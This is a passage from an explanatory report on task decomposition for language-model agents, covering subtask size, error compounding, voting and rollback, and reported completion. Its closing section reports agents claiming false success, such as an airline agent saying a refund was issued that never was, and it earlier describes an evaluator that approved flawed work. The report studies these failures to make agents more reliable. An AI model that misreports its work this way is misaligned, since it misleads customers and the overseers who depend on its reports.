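| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1 | 57.8 | 21.1 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 59.3 | 18.9 | 14.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.1 | 41.6 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.8 | 33.0 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9 | 27.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.7 | 23.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

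On missions needing ten or more subgoals, no model wrote a list that worked unaided, but between 53% and 72% of the lists succeeded with OmniBot's help. Most of the missing subgoals were steps implied but not stated in the mission. The models supplied only 23% of the door openings these missions required. They usually included the doors named in the mission and left out the others on the way. For example, GPT-5.4 had to open a red door, go to a blue one and pick up a green key. Its list included opening the red door, but OmniBot had to add three more door openings for the rest of the route.

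The zero comes from only 19 missions, and the test was partly stricter than the task. OmniBot's own plans include a step for putting down any object it has picked up, even when the mission doesn't ask for this, which a model had no reason to guess. An ambiguous instruction about where to stand also lowered Opus 4.6's scores. But missing steps for opening doors were a more common obstacle than either. On the long missions, the first step OmniBot had to add was opening a door in 46% to 89% of lists, depending on the model.

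Most language-model agents would cope with a plan that omits opening a door better than the precision rate implies, because they read the result of each action and can open the door when they find it closed. The 6-subgoal list is a good plan for such an agent but useless to a program that follows instructions literally, so whether subgoals are the right size depends on the executor. Asking the planner for all 22 subgoals would be a poor remedy, since no model could reliably write a list that long.

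### A coarse plan with detail added late

The engineer who built the game maker at Anthropic dealt with this problem by leaving the technical details open in the plan and giving each one-feature sprint a detailed list of criteria, such as the 27 for the level editor.

The executor and the evaluator, which was this harness's verifier, wrote those criteria just before each sprint. The executor proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. They exchanged replies in shared files until they agreed, before the executor wrote any code. Because the earlier sprints were already finished, the criteria could fit the application as it was, whereas the planner would have had to guess what it would look like if it had written them at the start.

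Short sprints are useful only if the check at the end finds the faults, and at first it often did not. In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious functions. The engineer read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. This took several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

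The pieces of work became larger with each new model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), an earlier harness worked on one feature at a time and started each session with a fresh agent, passing on notes from the previous session. With Opus 4.5 (2025), the engineer kept the one-feature sprints but ran the agent in a single session, with automatic summaries of the older parts. With Opus 4.6 (2026), he removed the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the build.

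The music program that Opus 4.6 built under this last arrangement took about four hours and cost $124 in tokens. The executor stayed coherent without the sprints, but it still left steps out. The evaluator found that the user could not drag clips along the timeline and that several effects had no visual controls. After a round of repairs, the record button still switched on and off without recording from the microphone. These omissions resemble the missing doors in LLM-BabyBench, where the main parts were also present without some of the actions needed to make them usable.

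Opus 4.6 built a smaller application without a planner, which suggests that the planner had been deciding how much to build as well as dividing the work into manageable pieces. A more reliable executor did not remove the need for that decision.

All this is one developer's account of a small number of runs. The harness cost more than twenty times as much as the single agent, but it also had a planner, an evaluator and a much more ambitious specification, so it is unknown how much of the cost came from the sprints. The comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also involves two different applications. When the engineer removed many parts of the harness at once, the results got worse and he could not tell which parts mattered, so he switched to removing one at a time.

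Zheng and colleagues made a more controlled comparison with GLM-5.2 (2026) on 104 everyday tasks, such as revising a slide deck with material from the web. They ran the same model with and without splitting, and with and without a final check and repair:

| Harness | Mean score (0 to 1) | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 |
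| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 |

Splitting raised the score as much as a final check did, but took far more time and about 60% more tool calls. It seems to have helped mainly by preventing complete failures. Tasks scoring zero fell from nine to three, while perfect scores rose only from 52 to 54. On 12 tasks, the agent with neither splitting nor a final check scored higher than the agent with both. Some of those results may be due to chance, since the model's output varies between runs, but they give little reason to split every task by default.

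### Too many workers

Some agents split a task so that several executors can work at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, which search separately and report back. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. The agents also searched endlessly for nonexistent sources and distracted one another with too many updates.

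Vague handoffs caused much of the waste. The lead agent sometimes told its subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. The developers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. A good handoff therefore takes a substantial amount of text to write and read, even when the subtask is small.

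The lead agent was also bad at judging how much work a question needed, so the developers added rules to its instructions. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten subagents with clearly separate responsibilities.

Splitting worked well when the parts were independent. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Subagents could look up different companies at the same time, while a single agent searched one company at a time and failed to find the answer. On Anthropic's internal research questions, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents (both 2025) outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%.

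Some of this gain may come from using more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a group of agents about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times the single agent's use. In a separate test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A fair test of splitting would give the single agent as many tokens as the group. Anthropic also considered the method a poor fit for most coding, because the parts of a program depend on one another more than the parts of a search do.

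*SquidAgent* (2026) turns the choice into a rule. Before a group of independent subtasks begins, the harness compares two estimates:

serial cost = sum of the costs of all the subtasks

parallel cost = cost of the slowest subtask + re-exploration + alignment

When several agents share a task, re-exploration is the work they repeat in getting to know the same material, and alignment is the work of making their results fit together. The harness runs the subtasks in parallel only if the estimate for doing so is lower than the estimate for one agent. Suppose four subtasks would take 2,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. One agent would need 12,000 tokens to do them in turn. The parallel estimate counts only the longest subtask, plus re-exploration and alignment. If re-exploration takes 4,000 tokens and alignment 2,000, the parallel estimate is 11,000 and the harness uses four agents. If alignment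 takes 3,500, the estimate rises to 12,500 and one agent does everything.

Because the rule counts only the slowest subtask, it is closer to a measure of waiting time than of total cost. In the first case, the four agents would save the user some time but use 18,000 tokens in total. Someone who pays by the token and is in no hurry would do better with one agent in both cases.

Writing the instructions also takes time. According to *APWA* (2026), which describes a system for running many subtasks at once, a language model can take seconds to describe a single subtask, whereas an ordinary program can specify millions with little delay. The system has the model write a template instead, which software can fill in many times. This works for jobs such as applying the same question to a thousand documents, but it doesn't speed up the handoffs when every subtask is different.

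### How people choose subgoals

Psychologists have studied a similar trade-off in people. In *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020), Correa, Ho and colleagues proposed that people choose subgoals to make good use of limited mental resources. They developed and tested this idea in a larger study, *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023).

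Their example is a walk from work to the post office by someone who rarely makes that trip directly. The person could work out the shortest route, or could first go to a familiar café and continue from there. The value of heading from a place s to a subgoal z is

R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) × [−|π| − t]

where π is a route, |π| is its length and t is the time spent finding it. P is the probability that the person's planning method produces that route in that time, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. Both the walking and the planning count as costs. If the direct route takes 10 minutes to walk and 6 to work out, its value is −16. If the route through the café takes 12 minutes to walk and only 1 to work out, its value is −13, so the café is a good subgoal even though it makes the walk longer.

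For a longer trip, the person chooses the sequence of subgoals with the highest total value. Correa and colleagues define the best set of subgoals for an environment as the one with the highest average value over all the trips a person may need to make there. A café near many routes is therefore more useful as a subgoal than one that helps with a single errand.

The best subgoals also depend on how the planner searches. On a simple grid, a subgoal halfway to the destination reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk. A random walk can reach the destination without passing the halfway point, and it then has to keep going until it finds the subgoal.

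To test the theory, Correa and colleagues had 806 people each learn one of 30 small networks of eight places by making a series of trips. The participants then named the places they would use as subgoals. The theory predicted their choices better than other accounts of what subgoals are for. A simple rule, that people favour places lying on many of the shortest routes, predicted them better still. This rule gives nearly the same answers as one version of the theory. People may use it as an approximation, because calculating the best subgoals by brute force takes more work than solving the original task.

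A language-model planner has the same difficulty, since time spent perfecting the split adds to the total time the task takes. But the theory leaves out a large part of an agent's overhead. A person who reaches the café still remembers why they set out, whereas an executor with a fresh context window has only the information in its instructions. Subgoals that suit a person may therefore be too closely spaced for an agent that starts each subtask afresh.

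### Whether the right size changes as models improve

The best subtask length for a model increases as the model makes fewer mistakes, if nothing else changes. The removal of the sprints for Opus 4.6 fits this, as do the large differences in horizon length between the models in LLM-BabyBench. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* suggests the best size may also grow with a model's parameter count, but leaves the question open. Testing several subtask sizes on each of several models, with the same tasks and harness, would give firmer evidence.

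The evidence so far is mainly about tasks that are split because a model cannot work reliably for long. Some other reasons for splitting tasks remain even as models improve. Independent searches finish sooner when several agents share them, and a user may want to approve one part of a project before paying for the next. In the Anthropic experiment, the planner's list of features stayed useful after the sprints were removed because it recorded what the application should contain. An agent can work through such a list in one long session.

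A harness can also adjust the size of subtasks as it runs. ADaPT starts with the coarsest plan and splits a subtask only after the executor fails at it, so weaker models end up with finer subtasks, and a strong model may never need a split. The designer doesn't have to predict the right size for each new model, provided that the harness can recognize a failed attempt and undo its effects.

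## How errors build up across subtasks

If the check on a subtask misses an error, the error can spread to everything built on that subtask. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that builds an intermediate database table and forgets to exclude deleted records. All its later analyses use that table, so their totals are too high. The later queries contain no mistakes of their own and their results agree with one another, so they don't reveal the error in the table.

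### The compounding formula

Suppose a single error spoils a task of n steps and the steps are independent. As in the cost model for subtask size, an agent with step accuracy p then avoids any error with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln s / ln p

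For a step accuracy of 99% and a level of 50%, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. The formula gives these approximate horizons, in steps:

| Step accuracy | Error rate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

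Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of short questions, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. A model can therefore seem to have stopped improving while the length of the tasks it can finish still grows exponentially. Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to reach a pessimistic conclusion in a 2023 talk, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

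Splitting a task does not by itself stop errors from accumulating. By the same formula, an agent with 99% step accuracy completes 120 steps without error 30% of the time. If a planner divides the task into twelve subtasks of ten steps, the agent completes each subtask correctly 90.4% of the time and all twelve 0.904¹², or again 30%, of the time. Splitting helps only if something happens between subtasks, such as a check, or if the executor makes fewer mistakes on shorter subtasks.

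Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes every step has the same chance of an error, regardless of what came before, and that the agent never corrects an error. Real agents depart from both assumptions. The horizon is shorter than the formula predicts if errors make further errors more likely, and longer if the agent repairs some of its errors.

If an agent catches and fixes a share c of its errors before they do any damage, the rate of harmful errors falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c), and the horizon grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − c). An agent with 99% step accuracy that repairs nine errors in ten gets as far as one with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. The greedy agent in the knowledge-graph tests recovered after 5.4% of its first errors, and a repair rate that low would extend a 69-step horizon to only 73 steps.

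### Mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes

To test whether step accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

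The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models (both 2025) with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of an error-free run fall below 50% within 15 turns. A model with constant step accuracy would do that badly only if its accuracy were below about 95.5%. Qwen3-32B started well above that, so it must have become less accurate during the run.

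The accuracy of individual turns fell. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. Earlier errors therefore did not count against later turns, so the decline came from new errors.

This could happen because the context gets longer or because it fills with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history, chose what share of those answers were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on turn 1, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

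The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B (versions from 2024 and 2025) were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone did them little harm, but they too got worse as the history filled with errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

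The Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they could reason before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the answer right, not merely to continue the text. It may also be because the context left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each turn independently. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and it tested only one family of thinking models on one kind of arithmetic.

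In a separate test, thinking models from several companies each received a long list of words in a single prompt and had to add up the words' numbers. The longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (all 2025). Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words.

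If errors occurred at a constant rate, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one uncorrected error in 9,750 additions, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in 1,900. But these models gave only one answer each, so the test doesn't measure how they would respond to a history of wrong answers. The test also differs from an agent's work because a model could in principle add many numbers in parallel. When the researchers replaced addition with multiplying a chain of matrices, which is harder to do in parallel, reasoning again made a large difference.

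Self-conditioning is harder to identify in agents that do more varied work. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for runs in which the agent kept repeating its earlier mistakes. They judged that about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. One WebShop agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. An agent might also do this because it can't find a better approach, so the percentages measure how common such repetition is, not how often earlier mistakes caused it.

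One remedy, asking the model to recheck its total on every turn, helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks soon filled the context window and accuracy collapsed. The thinking versions of Qwen3 gained very little from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it. Deleting old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and it did better as that number was reduced.

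Deleting old turns works in this task because the next total depends only on the last total and the new number. A coding agent cannot simply discard the first half of a project, but it can start each subtask with a fresh context and a short handoff, which would remove the record of earlier mistakes in much the same way. The cost model for subtask size left out this benefit of splitting. A fresh context does not correct mistakes in the work itself, so if the handoff contains a wrong total, the next executor will carry on from it.

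### Time horizons and a constant risk of failure

METR, an organization that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures horizons in time instead of steps. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and, among models from 2025, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5.

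The figures for the recent models are probably too high, because a correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) lowered such values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. According to the accompanying page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the agent itself works for 16 hours, or that it can be trusted with every shorter task.

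Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation of METR's earlier data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has a constant hazard rate. For every minute of work that the task would take a person, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing. If T is the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t is

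S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, and T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Ord's model implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and that its 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was originally given as 320 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be 103 minutes and its 99% horizon less than 5 minutes. Someone who needs 99% reliability could then delegate only very short tasks to it. The 80% and 99% horizons are predictions of Ord's model, not measurements by METR.

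A constant hazard rate seems to conflict with the evidence that errors become more likely during a run. In LLM-BabyBench, Claude Opus 4.6's success on long routes also fell much faster than its results on short ones would predict. However, METR's agents can run programs, read the error messages and fix their mistakes, so their hazard rate covers only the errors they fail to repair. In the running-sum task, by contrast, a single mistake spoils the run.

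Averaging over different kinds of tasks can also hide a changing risk. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its average is 50%. With a constant hazard for each kind, it would succeed on 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, for an average of 41%. A single constant hazard fitted to the one-hour average would predict 25%. Mixing tasks makes average success fall more slowly with length, while self-conditioning makes it fall faster, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. The risk may therefore change within a run even if a constant hazard fits METR's averages well.

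### Where long runs go wrong

Wang, Bai and colleagues studied the effect of task length by extending tasks that agents could already do. They either inserted steps that the agent could not skip or joined several independent tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs from agents based on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet (both 2025), working on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

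In all four settings, success held up or declined gradually for the first few extensions and then dropped sharply. The compounding formula instead predicts that success falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off. A sudden drop fits better with a risk that grows during the run, whether from earlier mistakes or from a crowded context. The task length at which success dropped varied widely. Web agents failed after very few extensions, while agents working on operating systems and databases lasted longer. GPT-5-mini's starting scores on the web and operating-system tasks were probably inflated, because the researchers chose the original tasks from those it had completed perfectly.

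To classify the failures, the researchers distinguished errors in the plan for a subtask from errors in a single action. A sub-plan error occurs when the agent identifies the overall goal correctly but breaks it into steps that are wrong, incomplete, inefficient or badly ordered. For example, an agent makes a sub-plan error if it deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data, even if it enters every command correctly. An action error is a wrong command entered while following a sensible plan.

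Sub-plan errors made up at most 72.5% of failures, a figure that also includes wrong actions, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and the accumulation of earlier errors. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. Wang, Bai and colleagues regard sub-plan errors as especially damaging because they tend to happen early, when many later steps depend on them.

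These percentages come from a language model's labels for the runs. On 40 test runs, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61. A single run can also contain several kinds of failure, as when an agent forgets a constraint and then makes a plan that violates it. The exact shares therefore depend partly on how the labeller classifies a failure.

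Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the step at which web agents went wrong on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working imitations of real websites, such as an online shop and a discussion forum. The most common failure was getting stuck partway, usually by repeating the same few actions. It accounted for about 42% to 49% of failures in agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and two versions of Gemma.

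A program based on Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each failed run with successful runs on the same task and marked the first step where the failed run differed significantly. If an agent got caught in a loop, the program marked the step where the loop began. In one task, the agent had to find a college in Pennsylvania where the television series *The Chair* was filmed. At its third step, it opened the page for a 2007 film of the same name. All its later steps followed from that choice, so counting them as separate errors would have exaggerated how unreliable the agent was.

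The first difference from a successful run is not always a mistake, because many tasks have more than one solution. Wang, Gooding and colleagues tested the subgoals that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for these tasks and found that about 40% of successful runs had skipped at least one. They also checked the program against human labels, but only for the type of failure, not the step where it began. The method is therefore best at finding likely causes, which a developer can then confirm by restarting the run just before the marked step with a different action.

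*LongCLI-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long command-line tasks, likewise finds that agents often fail early, with most tasks stalling before they are 30% complete. A constant risk of failure at each step would produce much the same result, because fewer runs reach the later steps. For example, if an agent completes 10% of its tasks and is equally likely to fail at every step, 55% of its failures will occur in the first 30% of the task. Testing whether the early steps are harder would require comparing the number of failures at each stage with the number of runs that reached it.

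### A million moves without an error

An agent can also keep errors from spreading by correcting each step before it takes the next one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, from November 2025, describes MAKER, a system that does this for the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

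MAKER makes each move a subtask of its own:

1. The harness starts a fresh call to the model with the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. The harness discards a reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again. It does not try to repair the reply.
3. Each remaining reply counts as a vote for its move and position. The harness keeps collecting votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
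4. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

The reliability of the vote follows from a short calculation. Suppose only two answers compete and each vote goes to the correct one with probability p. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins, with j votes for the wrong answer and j + k for the correct one. The probability of this sequence is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. If every vote in it went the other way, the wrong answer would win, and the probability would be pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The ratio between the two is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever the value of j. Since every sequence has a mirror image of this kind, the same ratio gives the odds that the correct answer wins the vote. The chance of choosing the wrong one is therefore

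error per step = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

With a step accuracy of 99%, each additional vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely:

| Lead required (k) | Error per move | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | almost 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | almost 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
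| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

With a lead of three votes, the whole solution would be expected to contain about one error. A lead of four would take a third more votes and almost certainly produce a run with no errors. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this accuracy, a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

For the full run, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini (2025), a small model without special training in reasoning. When its replies were short, it made on the order of one error per thousand moves, so a lead of three votes was enough. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

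Sinha and colleagues found that voting made little difference in their running-sum task. One likely reason is that their model produced all its votes for a turn from the same long history, which included its earlier mistakes. In MAKER, each call contains only the current position. MAKER's error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, which suggests that fresh calls kept the risk of error close to constant. MAKER in effect creates the conditions that the compounding formula assumes, and it also corrects errors, which the formula does not account for.

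Voting on longer subtasks would be much less efficient, because a vote is useful only if the model gets every move in it right. According to the paper's formula, a model with 99% step accuracy would use about 2.7 times as many tokens if each call covered 100 moves instead of one, and about 23,000 times as many if each covered 1,000. The formula ignores the overhead of handing off from one call to the next, which is small in the Towers of Hanoi because a list of 20 disks contains all the information needed for the next call.

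### Shared errors and a ready-made strategy

Voting works only if different calls tend not to make the same mistake. In two preliminary runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong in both. The full run included some harder positions. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes because many replies treated the first number in a peg's list of disks as the top disk, when it was the bottom one, and so gave an illegal move.

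The paper's sample replies also suggest that MAKER had some luck here. Two of them contain the same misreading and the same illegal move, but give different resulting positions. MAKER counts votes for the move and position together, so the two replies counted as votes for different wrong answers.

Voting favors the model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong, so a small number of such positions could ruin a long run. Suppose the model is right only 40% of the time on one move in 100,000, and all its wrong replies agree. A run of 1,048,575 moves would contain about ten of these moves. If an answer needs a lead of four votes to be accepted, the correct answer would win each of them only 16.5% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reply. Requiring a larger lead would lower its chances further.

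Discarding suspect replies reduces the risk that several votes on a move are wrong together. The error rate rose to around 10% for replies longer than about 700 tokens, and badly formatted replies often came from confused reasoning. When the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than independent errors would explain. Discarding those replies prevented some of these double errors. The researchers also suggest rewording the prompt between votes. Using several different models could help if they do not tend to make the same errors.

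The million moves show that the model can execute a plan reliably, not that it can find one, because the researchers gave it a complete strategy in every prompt. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The researchers had also decided what counted as a step and what information to pass on. The model had to apply a rule to a position, which a short computer program could also do.

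The paper itself distinguishes execution from insight and includes a small experiment in which the model decides how to split the task. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to divide a multiplication into simpler problems, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted again on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers. This is closer to planning, but multiplication has a familiar method and a single correct answer.

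Votes are harder to count when good answers can differ. Two programs may do the same thing without sharing a line, and two sensible plans may order their subtasks differently. The researchers propose that a language model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but its mistakes would affect the count.

### Rollback and replanning

After making an error, an agent can roll back to an earlier state of the work and try again. The later it notices the error, the more work it has to discard. If it notices a mistake in the third subtask after finishing the eighth, returning to the last good state discards six subtasks. The agent could instead correct the mistake without rolling back, but it would then have to find all the later work that depends on it. Wang, Bai and colleagues observe that as the work grows more complex, agents increasingly make local repairs without rechecking the underlying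 assumptions.

A full rollback has to restore the context as well as the files. The injected-error experiment suggests that a record of failed attempts can make the next attempt worse, at least for models that do not reason before answering. MAKER avoids this by leaving discarded replies out of later prompts, which works when a new call is likely to produce a different reply. An agent that makes the same mistake every time needs a record of what has already failed in its prompt, so a short note about the cause may work better than the full record or no record. This is an inference from the two experiments, neither of which tested such notes.

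Rollback also requires a saved state. The agent that deleted its backup too early cannot recover the data, even if it notices the mistake immediately. A harness can reduce this risk by saving the state before each subtask and by delaying irreversible actions until the work they depend on has passed its checks.

If the plan is wrong, the agent needs a new one, because returning to an earlier state will only lead it back to the same failure. ADaPT showed with GPT-3.5 that splitting a subtask after it fails can rescue many runs. Wang, Gooding and colleagues tested a different kind of replanning with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their agent keeps a checklist of subgoals and reviews its past actions and screenshots at every step to decide which subgoals it has reached and what to aim for next. If a subgoal is still open, the agent plans new actions to reach it.

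The checklist raised the agent's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 23.0% to 32.1%, or from about 38 to 53 of the 165 tasks. The benefit varied between websites (success rates in per cent):

| Website | Gemini 2.5 Pro | With subgoal checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum | 31.6 | 26.3 |
| Code repository | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Shop administration | 34.3 | 37.1 |
| Map | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Online shop | 13.3 | 28.9 |

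The loss on the discussion forum is a difference of one task out of 19. The gains on the code repository and the online shop are larger, but the comparison does not separate the effect of replanning from that of the extra reasoning at every step. Like ADaPT, this method relies on the model to judge its own progress.

Subgoals can also help during training. Reinforcement learning for web agents usually gives a reward only when the whole task succeeds, which makes it hard to tell which of many actions were useful. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2025) added smaller rewards for progress towards subgoals when they trained Gemma 3 12B. The model completed 43.0% of the tasks, compared with 35.1% when trained with WebRL, an established reinforcement learning method, and 30.9% when trained only to imitate successful runs.

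## Subtasks reported as done that are not done

An agent can repair a failed subtask only if the failure is detected, and often the only evidence is the agent's own report. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 of them continue or stop a run based on a signal from the model. The signal may be a phrase such as "task done", a call to a special tool, or a message with no tool call. If the signal is wrong, the harness moves on to the next subtask or ends the run with work unfinished.

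### Four endings to tell apart

An agent's report can match or miss the state of its work in several ways:

- False success is a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. In an example from Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it.
- Honest failure is an admission that the task is unfinished. The agent tells the customer that the refund needs manual approval and transfers them to a person.
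- Stopping early means ending the run while work remains. In a run that Wang, Wang and Wu recorded, an agent had to restore a mobile connection to at least 200 megabits per second, measured 27.5 and ended the run.
- Carrying on after the goal means failing to stop once the work is done. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, describe a household agent that turns on the right lamp, doesn't recognize that it has finished and keeps walking around the house.

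Stopping early is also a false success if the agent claims to have finished, but an agent can stop without claiming anything. Many harnesses end a turn whenever the model writes a message without a tool call, so an agent that writes "next I will notify the participants" may be stopped before it notifies anyone. In a set of scripted tasks with this stopping rule, Wang, Wang and Wu found that 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have called a tool.

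### False success in customer service

Advani measured false success on tau2-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. At the end of each conversation, a program checks whether the environment is in the required state, regardless of what the agent said. The 9,876 runs came from a public leaderboard and covered eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

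Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching the agent's last message in each for set phrases. Those such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of success, while those such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed" counted as honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

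| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, % of failures | Honest failure, % of failures | Ambiguous, % of failures | False success, % of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 | 10 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 | 10 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 | 0.4 |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36 | 44 | 21 | 6 |

When an agent fails, it claims success about 36% of the time. But a customer who reads a claim of success doesn't yet know whether the agent failed, so the share of such claims that are false is more useful to them. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all such claims would be false, and about 12% of those in retail.

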